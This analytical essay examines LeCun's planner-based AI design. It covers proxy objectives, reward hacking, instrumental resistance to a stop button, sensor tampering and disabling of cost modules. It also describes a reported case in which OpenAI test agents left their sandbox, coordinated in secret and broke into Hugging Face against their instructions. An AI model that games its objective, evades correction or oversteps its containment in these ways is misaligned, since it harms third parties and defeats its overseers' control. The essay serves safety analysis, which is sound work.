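OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to one of its research models. It found that complex cheating of this kind had become more frequent and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI did this review after the run, using monitors it had improved with what it already knew, so the review cannot show how the model would have behaved without that reinforcement.

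All these systems learned by trial and error. Training reinforced whatever scored well, including cheating, which may have become a habit that carries over to other tasks. LeCun's planner would not have this habit in its slow mode, because it compares predicted costs afresh each time it acts. How often trained agents cheat is therefore a poor guide to how often an explicit planner would.

This difference sometimes works against the planner. A learner has to happen on a loophole before training can reinforce it, whereas a planner with a good model could find one in its predictions the first time it runs. But a planner can only exploit what its actions can reach within its horizon, and a wheeled base can't travel far in ten half-second moves. The cases do show that competent engineers write objectives whose best-scoring behaviour surprises them, even for a task as simple as stacking two blocks.

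### What happens to whatever the cost omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves two theorems about objectives that leave out some of what people want. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's objective is a proxy for what people want. It depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of them. The robot keeps increasing the proxy as far as the world allows.

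The paper's first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged.

The paper acknowledges that the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Its second theorem concerns when it is not. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for people. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact.) Then the robot will eventually push people's utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.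 Given some technical conditions, it holds if each attribute yields less and less benefit for the resources it uses.

In one worked example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because they are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens when the proxy uses any other pair of attributes.

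Strictly speaking, the theorems don't cover the hospital robot, because neither of its objectives can always be improved. Its distance from the ward cannot fall below zero, and the half-metre rule is fully met once everyone is at least half a metre away. The robot delivers the medicine and parks. It may park across the fire door, but it has no reason to keep using up the hospital's other resources. A system tasked with minimising delivery times throughout the building is much closer to the model, because it can nearly always reduce them further.

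The theorems also assume that the proxy entirely leaves out some of what people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that a proxy could instead respond in a simplified way to everything people care about. The paper's own results cover such proxies. But its simplest result concerns a finite world in which designers test the proxy by how often it disagrees with people's values. If people regard no state as perfect, a test that allows even one state to differ can let through a proxy that leads to the worst possible outcome.

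One example is a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings. People value the setting that sends both trains straight on at 0.9 and the one that makes them crash at 0. A proxy can match people's values for the other three settings but give the crash a value of 1, and a powerful optimiser will then choose the crash. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and one such error is still enough to make the optimiser choose a crash.

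A proxy has more room for error if people regard several states as perfect. With 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, it has to be wrong about at least 101 before it can guarantee the worst outcome, because it has to underrate every perfect state and overrate a terrible one. But these results show only that a catastrophic proxy could pass the test, not how likely that is. A random error would rarely turn a crash into the highest-valued state.

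### When nobody can game a proxy

An imperfect cost would still be good enough if lowering it could never make matters worse for people. In 2022, Joar Skalse and others studied when this condition holds. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy improves the proxy score but worsens the true one. According to Cross and colleagues' summary of the result, essentially all pairs of reward functions are hackable.

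The theorem assumes a fixed environment, scores that add up over the states visited and actions taken, and a set of policies that includes at least one policy along with every small variation on it, including variations that sometimes choose actions at random. Under these assumptions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true score does, except in the trivial case where either the proxy or the true score rates every policy the same.

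A policy's expected score is the sum of the scores for each state-action pair, weighted by how often that pair occurs. The expected proxy score and the expected true score are therefore both linear functions of the same frequencies. Unless the two functions increase in exactly the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises the proxy score and lowers the true score.

Hackable proxies are not always dangerous. Suppose the robot's cost is 1 for each second of delay and 10 for each close pass, while the staff would assign 12 to a close pass. If avoiding a close pass takes 11 seconds, the robot chooses the close pass, but the staff would have preferred the wait. The proxy is hackable, yet the loss is only one unit by the staff's weights. The theorem doesn't measure the size of the loss, so a cost can fail its test and still work well enough.

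The result also depends on the agent having many policies to choose from. Suppose the robot has only three modes, and the staff prefer waiting to creeping forward and creeping forward to rushing. A proxy that gives waiting and creeping the same score and rushing a worse one is imperfect, but it never reverses the staff's preferences. A crude cost is therefore easier to defend on a machine with a few fixed modes than on a planner that can adjust every move continuously. A hard guardrail doesn't usually give the planner this advantage, because the plans it permits still include many small variations.

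### Adding guardrails one at a time

LeCun says that guardrails can be simple, and he wants many of them. The arithmetic in the recommendation example partly supports this. Suppose four things matter equally in the corridor: quick deliveries, distance from people, clear doorways and quiet. As in the example, the squares of their values can add up to at most 100, and no value can fall below zero.

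| Attributes in the cost | Value of each one included | Total for the people concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |

Each addition helps here, and the first three give most of the benefit, but only because no attribute can fall below zero. If the last omitted attribute could get worse without limit, and worsening it freed up something the cost rewards, the robot could do unlimited harm even with the other three in place. The number of guardrails is therefore a bad measure of progress, and how bad the worst omitted attribute can get matters more.

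In a real corridor, the engineers would not have a list of four to work through. If they forbid stopping in front of doors, the robot might wait in front of the lifts. If they forbid that too, it might drive up and down all night, which keeps the patients awake without breaking any rule about stopping. Each new rule is sensible, but after enough of them there may be nowhere left in a crowded corridor where the robot is allowed to stop.

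LeCun's comparison with laws is helpful up to a point. Laws do steer powerful organisations, and nobody expects them to cover everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar problem in economics, where contracts are routinely incomplete because people make mistakes, drafting is expensive or some terms are hard to enforce. Societies cope partly because courts interpret the gaps afterwards and because most people refrain from some things that no law mentions. A planner that minimises a written cost has no such restraint unless somebody builds it in.

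Simple guardrails work better when they limit what the robot can do. Capping its speed at walking pace reduces the harm from collisions with people, glass doors and oxygen cylinders, whether or not anybody listed them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an ideal version, in which the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any improvement in the proxy is then a real improvement, provided the proxy weighs the remaining attributes correctly. They concede that this is hard to require when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. A speed cap gives a small part of that protection but slows deliveries.

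LeCun also answers that engineers can refine the guardrails as they learn. Theory supports him under certain conditions. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people inspect the world at regular intervals and can then change the proxy or switch the robot off. If the proxy always contains the attributes that matter most to people at that moment, relative to the resources they use, then small improvements in the proxy are guaranteed to help. This guarantee also requires that the robot not waste resources and that it change the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot is allowed to waste resources, switching it off at once gives the best available guarantee. If the robot also leaves the omitted attributes alone between inspections, and people choose the right attributes each time, the process converges on the best possible state.

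None of this is a reason to leave the cost unchanged forever. LeCun could fairly answer that "immutable" only means the agent cannot change its own cost. A commenter on *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes a similar point, describing an immutable module as one that learns very slowly, with engineers updating it between versions. But then safety comes from the whole process of inspecting and revising the cost, which works only if the robot lets people carry it out.

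### Why a planner might resist correction

A planner can avoid correction even if its cost contains nothing about staying switched on. Suppose the robot is 18 metres from the ward and correctly predicts that the nurse ahead will press its stop button. Staying on course would leave it 18 metres from the ward, while a detour round the nurse would leave it 12 metres away. The planner takes the detour because it ends closer to the ward.

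Very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. This general pattern is called instrumental convergence. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* paraphrases LeCun's objection that domination is a trait of human evolution, not a logical consequence of intelligence. He may well be right about the desire to dominate, but his objection doesn't answer this argument, because the robot that avoids the nurse has no such desire.

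AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post on LeCun's unsolved alignment problem, applies the argument to three of the drives LeCun suggests for the intrinsic cost. One is hunger, which for a robot could be a penalty for a low battery. If the robot predicts that people may not recharge it, it will assign a lower cost to plans that secure power without their permission, which might include talking people into recharging it or getting to a charger on its own.

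Pain works the same way, because people might damage the robot or fail to protect it. Curiosity does too, because people might give the robot nothing new to do. In each case, people control something that affects the robot's cost, and the robot can lower its expected cost by taking control of that thing itself.

Byrnes sees two problems with removing these drives. Curiosity may be essential for the system to learn at all, and useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. He agrees that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make excellent colleagues, but points out that they also have motives such as kindness and friendship. LeCun wants the system to have equivalents of those motives too. Byrnes doubts that anyone yet knows how to write them, partly because a frozen classifier of human joy might misjudge unfamiliar situations. Even if someone did,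 he sees no strong reason to expect these motives to outweigh the other drives whenever they conflict.

For a delivery robot with a five-second horizon, the battery penalty is unlikely to cause anything worse than leaving for the charger in the middle of a job. LeCun's critic could extend the penalty's effects a little, because it may learn to assign a high cost to the sight of a technician if the battery has often run flat after a technician took the robot away. But Byrnes is writing about machines that can do scientific research and persuade people, and his argument depends on the planner being able to foresee how people will respond to it. A planner with a perfect world model and a long horizon would be able to do this.

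LeCun could put submission to humans above all the drives, as a hard constraint, so that a nearly empty battery could not outweigh it. The designers would still have to say what submission means. If the rule is to obey every instruction from the staff, the robot can comply perfectly by staying where it hears none. If the rule is never to avoid the staff, they have to define avoiding, and a robot that takes a different corridor may have an innocent reason. (A robot that was uncertain about its own objective might have a reason to welcome the nurse's correction, but then the objective would no longer be a fixed cost.)

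### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents had to retrieve a secret string from a program using one particular vulnerability. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

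Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research studied the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already worked out the secret string another way, but they had read about the test online and expected its scorer to check how they had found the string. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so they gained nothing from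 the attack.

LeCun is not alarmed by this or similar incidents, which he attributes to poor human oversight and system design and considers entirely preventable. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini's (2026) interview with him for Fortune, he says that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

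He has a good case on oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, about two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

LeCun's claim that the agents did what OpenAI asked is wrong if the instructions are taken as the request. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the intended vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. They also concluded that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. LeCun is closer to the truth if OpenAI's request is taken to be the score, though even then the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer they had partly imagined.

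The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and inferred the motives largely from the agents' written reasoning. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. But it is much easier to establish what the agents were instructed to do than why they disobeyed.

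LeCun's reading raises a problem for his own proposal. If the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked and still broke into another company, faithfully following an objective is not enough to make a system safe. A planner that faithfully minimises its cost would have the same weakness wherever the cost left out something people want. LeCun also blames the sandbox, which is a barrier around the agents, not part of their objective. He may be right that a better sandbox would have stopped them, but that is an argument for containment, which a planner with a badly specified cost would need just as much.

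In one respect, the investigators' account is more favorable to LeCun's design than his own account is. If the agents understood a rule and broke it, a locked hard constraint could prevent that kind of failure. LeCun could also say, with some justification, that these agents were language models, which he wants to replace.

But somebody would have had to write the constraint. "Stay within the scope of the test" is easy to say in English, but it is hard to write a function that determines, for any predicted state of a computer network, whether the agent has exceeded that scope. A ban on breaking into Hugging Face would have been much easier to write, but its author would have had to know in advance that the agents would go there.

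## Checking whether a hard-coded cost can read a learned world model

The half-metre rule takes one sentence in English because everyone already knows what a person is. But the cost function in LeCun's design receives only a latent state, perhaps a few hundred numbers, and some code has to work out from them whether anyone is too close to the robot.

The two conditions for safety, an accurate model and a good cost, therefore depend on each other. Suppose the robot's encoder, the network that turns sensor readings into a latent state, gives an empty wheelchair and an occupied one the same latent state. The world model could predict the next latent state perfectly, with zero model error, and the robot could still shove a patient aside as if the chair were empty. In the sum for harm, the injury counts as specification gap, although the fault lies in the encoder. Retraining the encoder may also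 change the numbers that the cost takes as input, so the designers can't repair the encoder and leave the cost alone.

### What a cost term can read

A raw sensor reading is the easiest input to trust because it doesn't depend on what the world model has learned. Several of LeCun's examples for robots, such as overheating and a low battery, can be detected from readings like this. A force sensor in the bumper also provides a raw reading, but that reading doesn't show whether the robot hit a patient or a swing door, and it doesn't register a patient who falls while dodging the robot without touching it. The planner also needs the reading before the collision happens, so the world model has to predict it.

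Engineers could instead write a feature by hand, such as the distance from the robot's laser scanner to the nearest object that has moved in the last minute, and penalise the robot when that distance is below half a metre. Hospital staff could understand and correct this rule, but it would treat a swaying curtain as a person and ignore a patient lying still on the floor. The designers would also have to choose some of the state variables themselves, since nobody can write a formula over numbers they cannot interpret. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that programmers can usually understand a description of the world they designed, but not necessarily one the agent learned.

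Rules about injury or distress need a trained classifier. People label scenes, a network learns to reproduce the labels from the latent state, and the designers freeze the network and add its output to the cost. This is probably the only way to express most of what LeCun means by empathy. Labelling is hard, though, because people watching the video can't see what the latent state represents. When a commenter pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost would read latent states, not video, Byrnes replied that those states may include how the machine is conceptualising the scene. If somebody feels physically well but is distressed, the right label depends on whether the latent state represents their physical condition or their distress.

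A classifier also can't use information that never reached the latent state. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. When the world model had learned from a colour camera alone, the safety system failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

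In older control engineering, a designer lists temperature as a variable, so a robot without a thermometer can still track how unsure it is of the temperature. A learned latent state may have no temperature variable. Accuracy figures can hide this gap when most moments are safe, as they were here. A simple classifier labelled 87% of moments correctly from encoded colour images and 97% from infrared. On a scale where 1 means the images fully determine whether the wax is too hot, colour scored 0.22 and infrared 0.80.

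Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained a model to predict infrared images from colour ones, then removed the infrared camera. The arm now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. The cost had more information to use because the designers had trained the model to predict infrared images.

### What joint-embedding prediction leaves out

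LeCun's preferred way of training a world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder f turns each observation x into a latent state, and a predictor g tries to predict the next latent state from the present one. Training minimises

‖g(f(x[t])) − f(x[t+1])‖² + λR

The first term is the prediction error. The encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every scene the same numbers, so the second term, R, penalises this kind of collapse, and λ sets its weight. The formula does not require the latent state to contain enough information to rebuild the image. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that a model that must rebuild images uses capacity on texture and lighting, while JEPA discards what it cannot predict in the latent space.

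A detail can be hard to predict and still matter, unlike the exact pattern of floor reflections, which the hospital robot can do without. Pendharkar (2026) tested a very simple case in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*. Small greyscale images showed a predictably moving background and a corner patch that was randomly bright or dark at each step, and the patch alone determined the right action. After JEPA training, a simple classifier reading the latent state could tell whether the patch was bright or dark 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Enlarging the latent state from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised this only to 56%. A model trained to rebuild the images kept the patch perfectly, along with everything else in them.

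When Pendharkar also trained the model to predict rewards, the classifier's accuracy in recovering the patch rose to 77% with rewards supplied for only 2% of the steps, and to 100% with rewards for every step. For the robot, this would mean telling the model during training, at least occasionally, which moments were dangerous.

Pendharkar's patch affected nothing else in the images, which is unusual for something that matters. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that JEPA selects whole sets of features, so a feature can earn its place by helping to predict the others. They prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps, among the sets S that fit into the latent state, one with the largest possible value of

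I(S now; S next)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A traffic light that changes at random adds uncertainty about its own next colour but removes uncertainty about whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. In their tests, a random light became easier to read from the latent state the more it determined what happened to the pictures beside it.

In the hospital, a warning lamp outside the X-ray room comes on unpredictably, but people stop at the door when it does, so keeping the lamp in the model helps it track people. A patient's wince is less likely to be kept, because it is brief, the robot can't predict it, and the patient may walk on exactly as before. A guardrail for empathy would need that kind of detail. How quickly a feature changes also matters. Levy and colleagues report that another group's model of the video game Pong kept the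 slowly changing score and suppressed the ball.

Features also compete for space in the latent state. In another of Levy and colleagues' experiments, each image contained two pairs of pictures, and making one pair more predictable pushed the other out of the latent state, even though that pair had not changed. If the hospital connected the robot to the lifts' highly regular status signals, the latent state might contain less information about the people in the corridor. These experiments used latent states of only three numbers, so the size of the effect in a real robot is unknown.

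A more realistic test used a world model from a paper that LeCun co-wrote. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, had a planner steer a ball through a maze containing a block that was plainly visible in the camera images. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. If two scenes have the same latent state, any function of that state must return the same result for both.

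They compared three safety filters, classifiers that reject dangerous actions, and set each to let through about 2% of all hazardous ones.

| What the filter reads | Scene pairs told apart | Hazards caused by the block that it accepted | Safe actions it refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| A latent state trained on safety labels as well as prediction | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
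| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

The planner's latent state retained almost no information about the block. Judged only by the overall 2% figure, the three filters would have looked equally safe, because most collisions were with walls, and all three filters could anticipate those collisions.

Neither explanation of what JEPA drops accounts well for this, because the block was perfectly predictable, staying in one place throughout each run, and it helped to predict where the ball would stop. The result doesn't refute Levy and colleagues' theorem, which assumes ideal training and a particular kind of regularisation. But engineers evidently can't rely on theory to work out what a model has kept, and have to test it with pairs of scenes like these.

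The separate encoder is a promising fix, though Mootz and colleagues tested it in only one environment. It also departs from LeCun's plan, because their filter evaluates the next action from the current image, whereas LeCun's guardrails score every predicted state up to the horizon. To score predicted states with a separate encoder, the robot would need a second world model that predicts the safety encoder's outputs.

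### When the world model keeps learning

Even a cost that reads the latent state correctly today may misread it after the model has learned more. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that JEPA's prediction error does not determine which number stands for what. Take an encoder f and a predictor p that make no errors, choose any invertible matrix A, and define

f′(x) = A f(x) and p′(z) = A p(A⁻¹z)

The new pair makes no errors either, but every latent state now consists of different numbers.

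Suppose the robot's latent state has only two numbers, the distance to the nearest person in metres and the brightness of the corridor from 0 to 1. The guardrail requires the first number to be at least 0.5. A plan that puts the robot 40 centimetres from a nurse in good light gives (0.4, 0.9), so the guardrail rejects it. If retraining swaps the two numbers, the same plan gives (0.9, 0.4) and the guardrail accepts it. The new model predicts exactly as well as the old one, so no test of its predictions would reveal the problem.

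Engineers can repair a change of this kind by running the old and new encoders on the same footage, finding the matrix that converts the new numbers into the old ones, and applying it before computing the cost. But learning can also change what the model distinguishes, and then there may be no exact conversion.

De Blanc says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of one description of the world and it replaces that description with a better one, in which the goal is no longer well defined. In his example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

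He also proposes a way to translate the goal for models with a finite number of states. A program looks for a map from the new states to the old ones, and another map back, so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. In his test, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. The best map the program found sends each end to the corresponding end and divides the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. Only the right-hand end of the new corridor then counts as success, so the goal is preserved.

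A guardrail on one of the middle positions would translate less accurately. Suppose the third of the four positions is in front of the fire door, and stopping there carries a penalty of 10. De Blanc's map assigns a penalty of 10 to stopping in the fourth of the five positions and about 5 to stopping in the middle one. If the door is actually at the middle position, the robot gets about half the intended penalty for blocking it and the full penalty for stopping somewhere harmless. The ends translate well because the agent can see when it has reached one, whereas the middle positions all look alike. De Blanc presents his method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models, so it can't be applied directly to a learned world model.

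A commenter under Byrnes's post suggests avoiding the crisis by keeping the world model nearly fixed as well, and updating it only between versions. Engineers could then retrain the classifier for each new version and test it before release. The commenter thinks the model's more abstract levels might have to stay much the same for five years at a time so that people can keep up. A cautious hospital would probably treat its robot this way anyway. But the robot couldn't learn about a rebuilt ward until the next release, and LeCun wants his agents to keep learning. He includes curiosity among their drives partly to give the world model varied experience. Updating only between versions also doesn't stop the encoder from dropping information within a version.

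### Getting the model to report what it represents

Another suggestion from the same discussion is to train separate networks to translate the world model's states into readable text, which the guardrail or a supervisor could then use. However, the translation might not be truthful. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021.

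In ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering, because predicting the footage requires it, but the footage doesn't reveal it.

Suppose the designers train a translator to answer whether anyone is hurt, and correct its answers to match what people conclude from the video. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites ARC's distinction between two translators this could produce. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. They give the same answers when the video shows everything relevant, so training on those cases can't separate them. They differ when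 the robot knocks somebody over behind a closed door, which is when the hospital most needs an accurate answer.

ARC sees the core difficulty as learning to map a machine's model of the world onto a person's, which it considers closely related to matching up ontologies. It offered prizes for solutions, and in the first round it assessed 30 proposals and awarded $70,000 to eight people. A later post on its site describes further approaches and gives one or two counterexamples to each. Other researchers have had some success with probes, which look, without using true/false labels, for directions in a network's internal activity that track whether a statement is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes this and related work as evidence that the relevant knowledge is often present in a model before the model expresses it reliably. That is encouraging, but a probe that works on questions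 people can answer might still be tracking what people would believe rather than what is true.

Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since stated the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions and its surroundings affect each other. Their paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, suggests they have little hope of solving it.

For the simplest guardrails, the hospital can avoid most of this. It could put pressure sensors in the floor for a few months and train the half-metre classifier on where people stood, rather than where someone watching the video thought they stood. Nobody can install a sensor for pain or consent, so the labels for those rules will still be people's impressions.

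### The frozen classifier of human joy

LeCun's paper doesn't explain how an agent would recognise joy in the people near it, so Byrnes suggests a plausible method. People watch footage from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether they seem joyful, whether it has company, whether anyone is praising it and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the rest. The designers then freeze the network and make it part of the cost.

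The network and the critic, which learns from the network's output, then have to evaluate situations unlike any in the labelled footage. Because the planner searches for low costs, it tends to find situations that either one rates too favourably.

Byrnes imagines an agent that discovers that films of happy people lower its cost, starts making its own, and finds that certain odd textures lower it even further. In another example, an agent straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, and they thank it for continuing. The classifier could give this the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes offers this as an illustration of what the classifier might get wrong, not as a forecast.

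The hospital robot can't make films or buy heroin, but it could still find that a poster of laughing children outside the paediatric ward produces a lower cost than any real patient, and park in front of it whenever it has no task. The staff would notice and move the poster, but Byrnes is worried about agents with far more ways to act, whose mistakes may be harder to notice or undo.

Feeding latent states to the classifier might help with the poster, if the model represents pictures and people differently. Byrnes accepts that this could make the classifier's errors less serious but sees no reason why it would eliminate them. It also doesn't correct the critic's errors. Another commenter suggests building the classifier on a network already trained to predict video. Byrnes agrees that this is good practice but says it doesn't address the hard part of the problem.

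Commenters also propose better targets than joy, such as how people today would judge the outcome if they were fully informed and free from manipulation. Byrnes thinks it is easy to improve on LeCun's sketch, but he has not found a cost that gives a strong reason to trust the resulting agent, even though he works on the problem full time.

He sees some promise in penalising plans that look unfamiliar, but expects the obvious ways of doing this to stop an agent from learning or doing research. This objection is much weaker for a delivery robot, which doesn't need to be inventive. Such classifiers are therefore easiest to defend in machines that do routine work, but LeCun hopes to build machines that can do much more than that.

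### Costs on the world and costs on observations

A designer could avoid interpreting latent states by defining the cost on the robot's own observations. De Blanc notes that this also avoids ontological crises, since the possible sensor readings stay the same however the agent's model changes. He rejects this approach because designers care about what happens in the world, and the agent may manipulate a signal that only stands for those events.

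If the penalty applies to every camera image that shows a person within half a metre, the robot can avoid it by pointing the camera at the ceiling. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme version of this, the delusion box, which lets an agent set its own observations to anything. An agent whose objective depends only on its observations has a strong incentive to use the box, even if it correctly predicts that the nurse will be hurt while its camera shows an empty corridor.

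A cost on the predicted state of the world removes this incentive, because the robot predicts that the nurse will still be there when the camera turns away, and the penalty still applies. LeCun's intrinsic cost is defined this way, on the estimated or predicted state of the world, but it works only if the latent state continues to represent people who are out of view. JEPA learns by predicting representations of further observations, so a patient whom the robot has passed and won't see again contributes little to its training objective. If the model stops representing her, the cost depends on what the camera shows instead of on the state of the world.

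A commenter under Byrnes's post describes a subtler evasion, in which an agent sets events in motion that will probably cause harm and avoids finding out whether they did. If the cost applies to the world, this evasion fails when the model predicts the harm during planning, but it succeeds when the harm comes after the planning horizon.

The same commenter worries that an agent could disable or bypass the cost module. LeCun's design has an advantage here, which Tom Everitt and colleagues have analysed for agents in general. A planner that scores predicted futures with its present cost function gains nothing by changing that function. Suppose the robot considers unplugging its guardrail and then brushing past the nurse. The guardrail is still connected during planning, so the close pass gets its full penalty, and the plan scores no better than brushing past her with the guardrail in place.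 An agent that instead tries to lower its module's future output would have a reason to unplug it.

LeCun's critic restores some of the planner's reason to seek situations where the guardrail fails, because the critic learns from the costs that the module has recorded. If a loose cable makes the guardrail record zero cost whenever the robot is in the basement, the critic will learn to predict low costs there, and the planner will favour plans that end there. If the robot once pulls the cable loose by accident, the critic may learn to predict low costs whenever the cable is loose, which would give the planner a reason to pull it again.

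## Checking whether the world model is accurate where the planner uses it

Even if the designers have found the right cost function and the latent state keeps all the information needed to compute it, the robot can still hurt someone because of errors in its world model. Engineers can look for these errors in single predictions on held-out recordings, in predictions over the full horizon, in the plans the planner selects, and in rare, dangerous outcomes. Published work relies heavily on single predictions.

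### Single steps and whole horizons

Engineers measure one-step error by giving the world model a recorded state and the action that followed, then comparing its prediction with the state recorded half a second later. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) notes that researchers routinely use this error, or something close to it, to choose between versions of a world model.

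The figure is hard to interpret for a JEPA model because each model measures distance in its own latent space. Cheung and He therefore train a small network, a decoder, to read physical positions from the latent states of real images, then freeze it and apply it to predicted latent states too. In the corridor, if the decoder located the nurse correctly from the real next image but not from the predicted state, the predictor would be at fault. If it got her position wrong both times, the test would show little about the predictor. That happened in one of their three simulated tasks, where the predictor accounted for only 0.3% of the measured error.

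*WorldBench* (2026) found that video-generating models, including Nvidia's Cosmos, tend to produce scenes that look realistic but get physical quantities wrong, so their accuracy can't be reliably judged by eye. For instance, a ball can follow a convincing arc without accelerating at 9.8 metres per second squared. A similar mistake about the hospital robot's brakes would be easy to overlook. If the model assumes that the brakes slow the robot by 1.25 metres per second every second, but they actually slow it by only 1, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs 1.13 metres to stop instead of the predicted 0.90.

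One-step error also doesn't determine how wrong the model will be at the end of a plan. Suppose each prediction misplaces the nurse by about a centimetre. If the errors are random and independent, the model will misplace her by about 3 centimetres after ten steps. If they all come from underestimating her speed, the error will be about 10 centimetres. And if one small error changes whether the model predicts she will pass on the left or the right, the final error could be as large as the width of the corridor. Engineers can measure the ten-step error by feeding the model its own predictions for ten steps, along with the recorded actions, and comparing the result with the recording.

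But the planner didn't choose the recorded actions, so even excellent figures over the full horizon may not hold for its own plans.

### The plans that the planner selects

A better test checks the model on plans that the planner itself selects. Engineers set up a scene, let the planner choose a plan, and have the robot carry it out. They then compare the plan's predicted cost with the coded cost of what happened. The robot normally replans every half second, so they have to switch replanning off. Otherwise it never carries out the last nine moves of a plan, and the engineers can't check the model's predictions about them. They would use dummies or a simulator for this, though Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator may leave out the same things as the system it is testing.

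Because of the optimiser's curse, the selected plans will probably cost somewhat more than predicted even if the model is unbiased. Model exploitation is worse, because beyond some point more search leads to worse outcomes. With invented figures for the hospital robot, it might look like this:

| Plans compared before each choice | Predicted cost of the selected plan | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 18 |
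| 100 | 15 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 27 |

When the planner considers 100 plans instead of 10, both the predicted cost and the real cost fall. With 1,000 plans, it starts to find some that have a low predicted cost only because the model is wrong, such as a route through a gap between a bed and the wall that is narrower than the model predicts. The predicted cost keeps falling while the real cost rises, so anyone who looked only at predicted costs would think the planner was improving.

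The results of such a test apply only to the planner and model tested, in the scenes the engineers set up. Retraining the model changes where it makes errors, so the planner may then find different bad plans. A plan that goes badly wrong once in 10,000 runs can also go unnoticed in the table's averages.

### Rare dangerous outcomes

For rare dangers, engineers need to know both the model's recall (the share of dangerous outcomes it predicts) and its precision (the share of its warnings that are correct). A robot runs into people when its model has low recall and keeps stopping unnecessarily when precision is low.

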